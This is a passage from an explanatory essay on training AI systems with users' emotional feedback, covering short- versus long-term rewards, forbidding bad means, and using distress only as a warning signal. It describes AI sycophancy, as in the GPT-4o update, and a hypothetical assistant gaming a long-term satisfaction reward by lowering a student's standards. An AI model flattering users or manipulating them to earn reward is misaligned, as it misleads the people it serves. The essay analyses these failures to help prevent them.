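People who favour rewarding good feelings can argue that these systems were all rewarded for short-term reactions. The Tencent reward stopped at the end of the conversation, and a thumb or an emoji records how someone feels in the moment. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the failed update, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, though it reported no results. The best evidence for a longer period comes from the hindsight experiment with shoppers, in which far fewer people had regrets when the chatbots were trained on feedback that took account of outcomes. A longer period seems to help with flattery that people notice within days or weeks.

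Rewarding long-term satisfaction could make things worse with more capable systems. Hibbard had proposed this kind of reward, and he admitted that the proposal was mistaken. If an assistant is rewarded for a student's satisfaction with her writing over a year, it could earn that reward by teaching her to write, or by spending the first month lowering her standards. An assistant rewarded only for tonight's session has no reason to spend a month doing that. For this reason, the critique of *The Era of Experience* considers short-term rewards as a safety measure that might reduce the danger. But they would also remove the system's ability to make good long-term plans, which is much of what people want from it.

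### Forbidding bad means

Another option is to keep the reward and rule out the worst ways of earning it. Hibbard did this by counting the dead as unhappy, and Cowen does it by ruling out attempts to manipulate people into sympathy for a character. The usual objection is that a system barred from one bad method will switch to the next most rewarding one, which may be just as bad and which nobody has thought to forbid.

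Attempts to restrain such systems have had mixed results. OpenAI's account suggests that a second reward can restrain sycophancy, but that an update can unintentionally upset the balance between rewards. Facebook tried to limit the spread of harmful posts by halving their ranking scores. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Even when halved, a score that high could put a post at the top of someone's feed. A proportional penalty can't contain a score that can grow without limit, so the designers would have needed to cap scores or exclude harmful posts altogether.

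A rule against gushing would not reduce the harm, because tone made no difference in Cheng's experiment. Li and colleagues suggest training models to keep an empathetic tone separate from their judgement of what the user did, but they haven't tested this.

### Using signals only to find problems

The most cautious remedy is to take emotional signals out of the reward and use them as warnings. In April 2019 Facebook introduced a way to demote posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions, which it had counted in a post's favor two years earlier. The documents don't make clear where the company used it or whether it worked. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is a good reason to read the conversation, whether or not a thumbs-up means something went right.

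The weakness of such warnings is that satisfied people don't trigger them. Users liked the flattering GPT‑4o, and Cheng's participants trusted the chatbots that misled them. In OpenAI's case, the warning came from experts who were judging the model's behavior rather than their own enjoyment of it.

Developers who treat users' distress only as a warning can still end up rewarding a model for avoiding it. If they retrain the model every time users sound upset, and release it once users no longer do, they select for a model that doesn't upset people, whatever its official reward was. To avoid this, they have to find out why each user was upset before changing anything, and leave the model as it is when the user needed to hear what it said.

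Even then, a model that knows the user's mood may soften its judgement, as the models did in Li's study. One precaution, suggested by the study's design, is for an assistant to assess the student's essay as if a stranger had written it, and to decide on its criticisms before it has access to her face or voice. It could then use her frown to choose the wording, order and timing of those criticisms, but it would still tell her that the third paragraph repeats the second.
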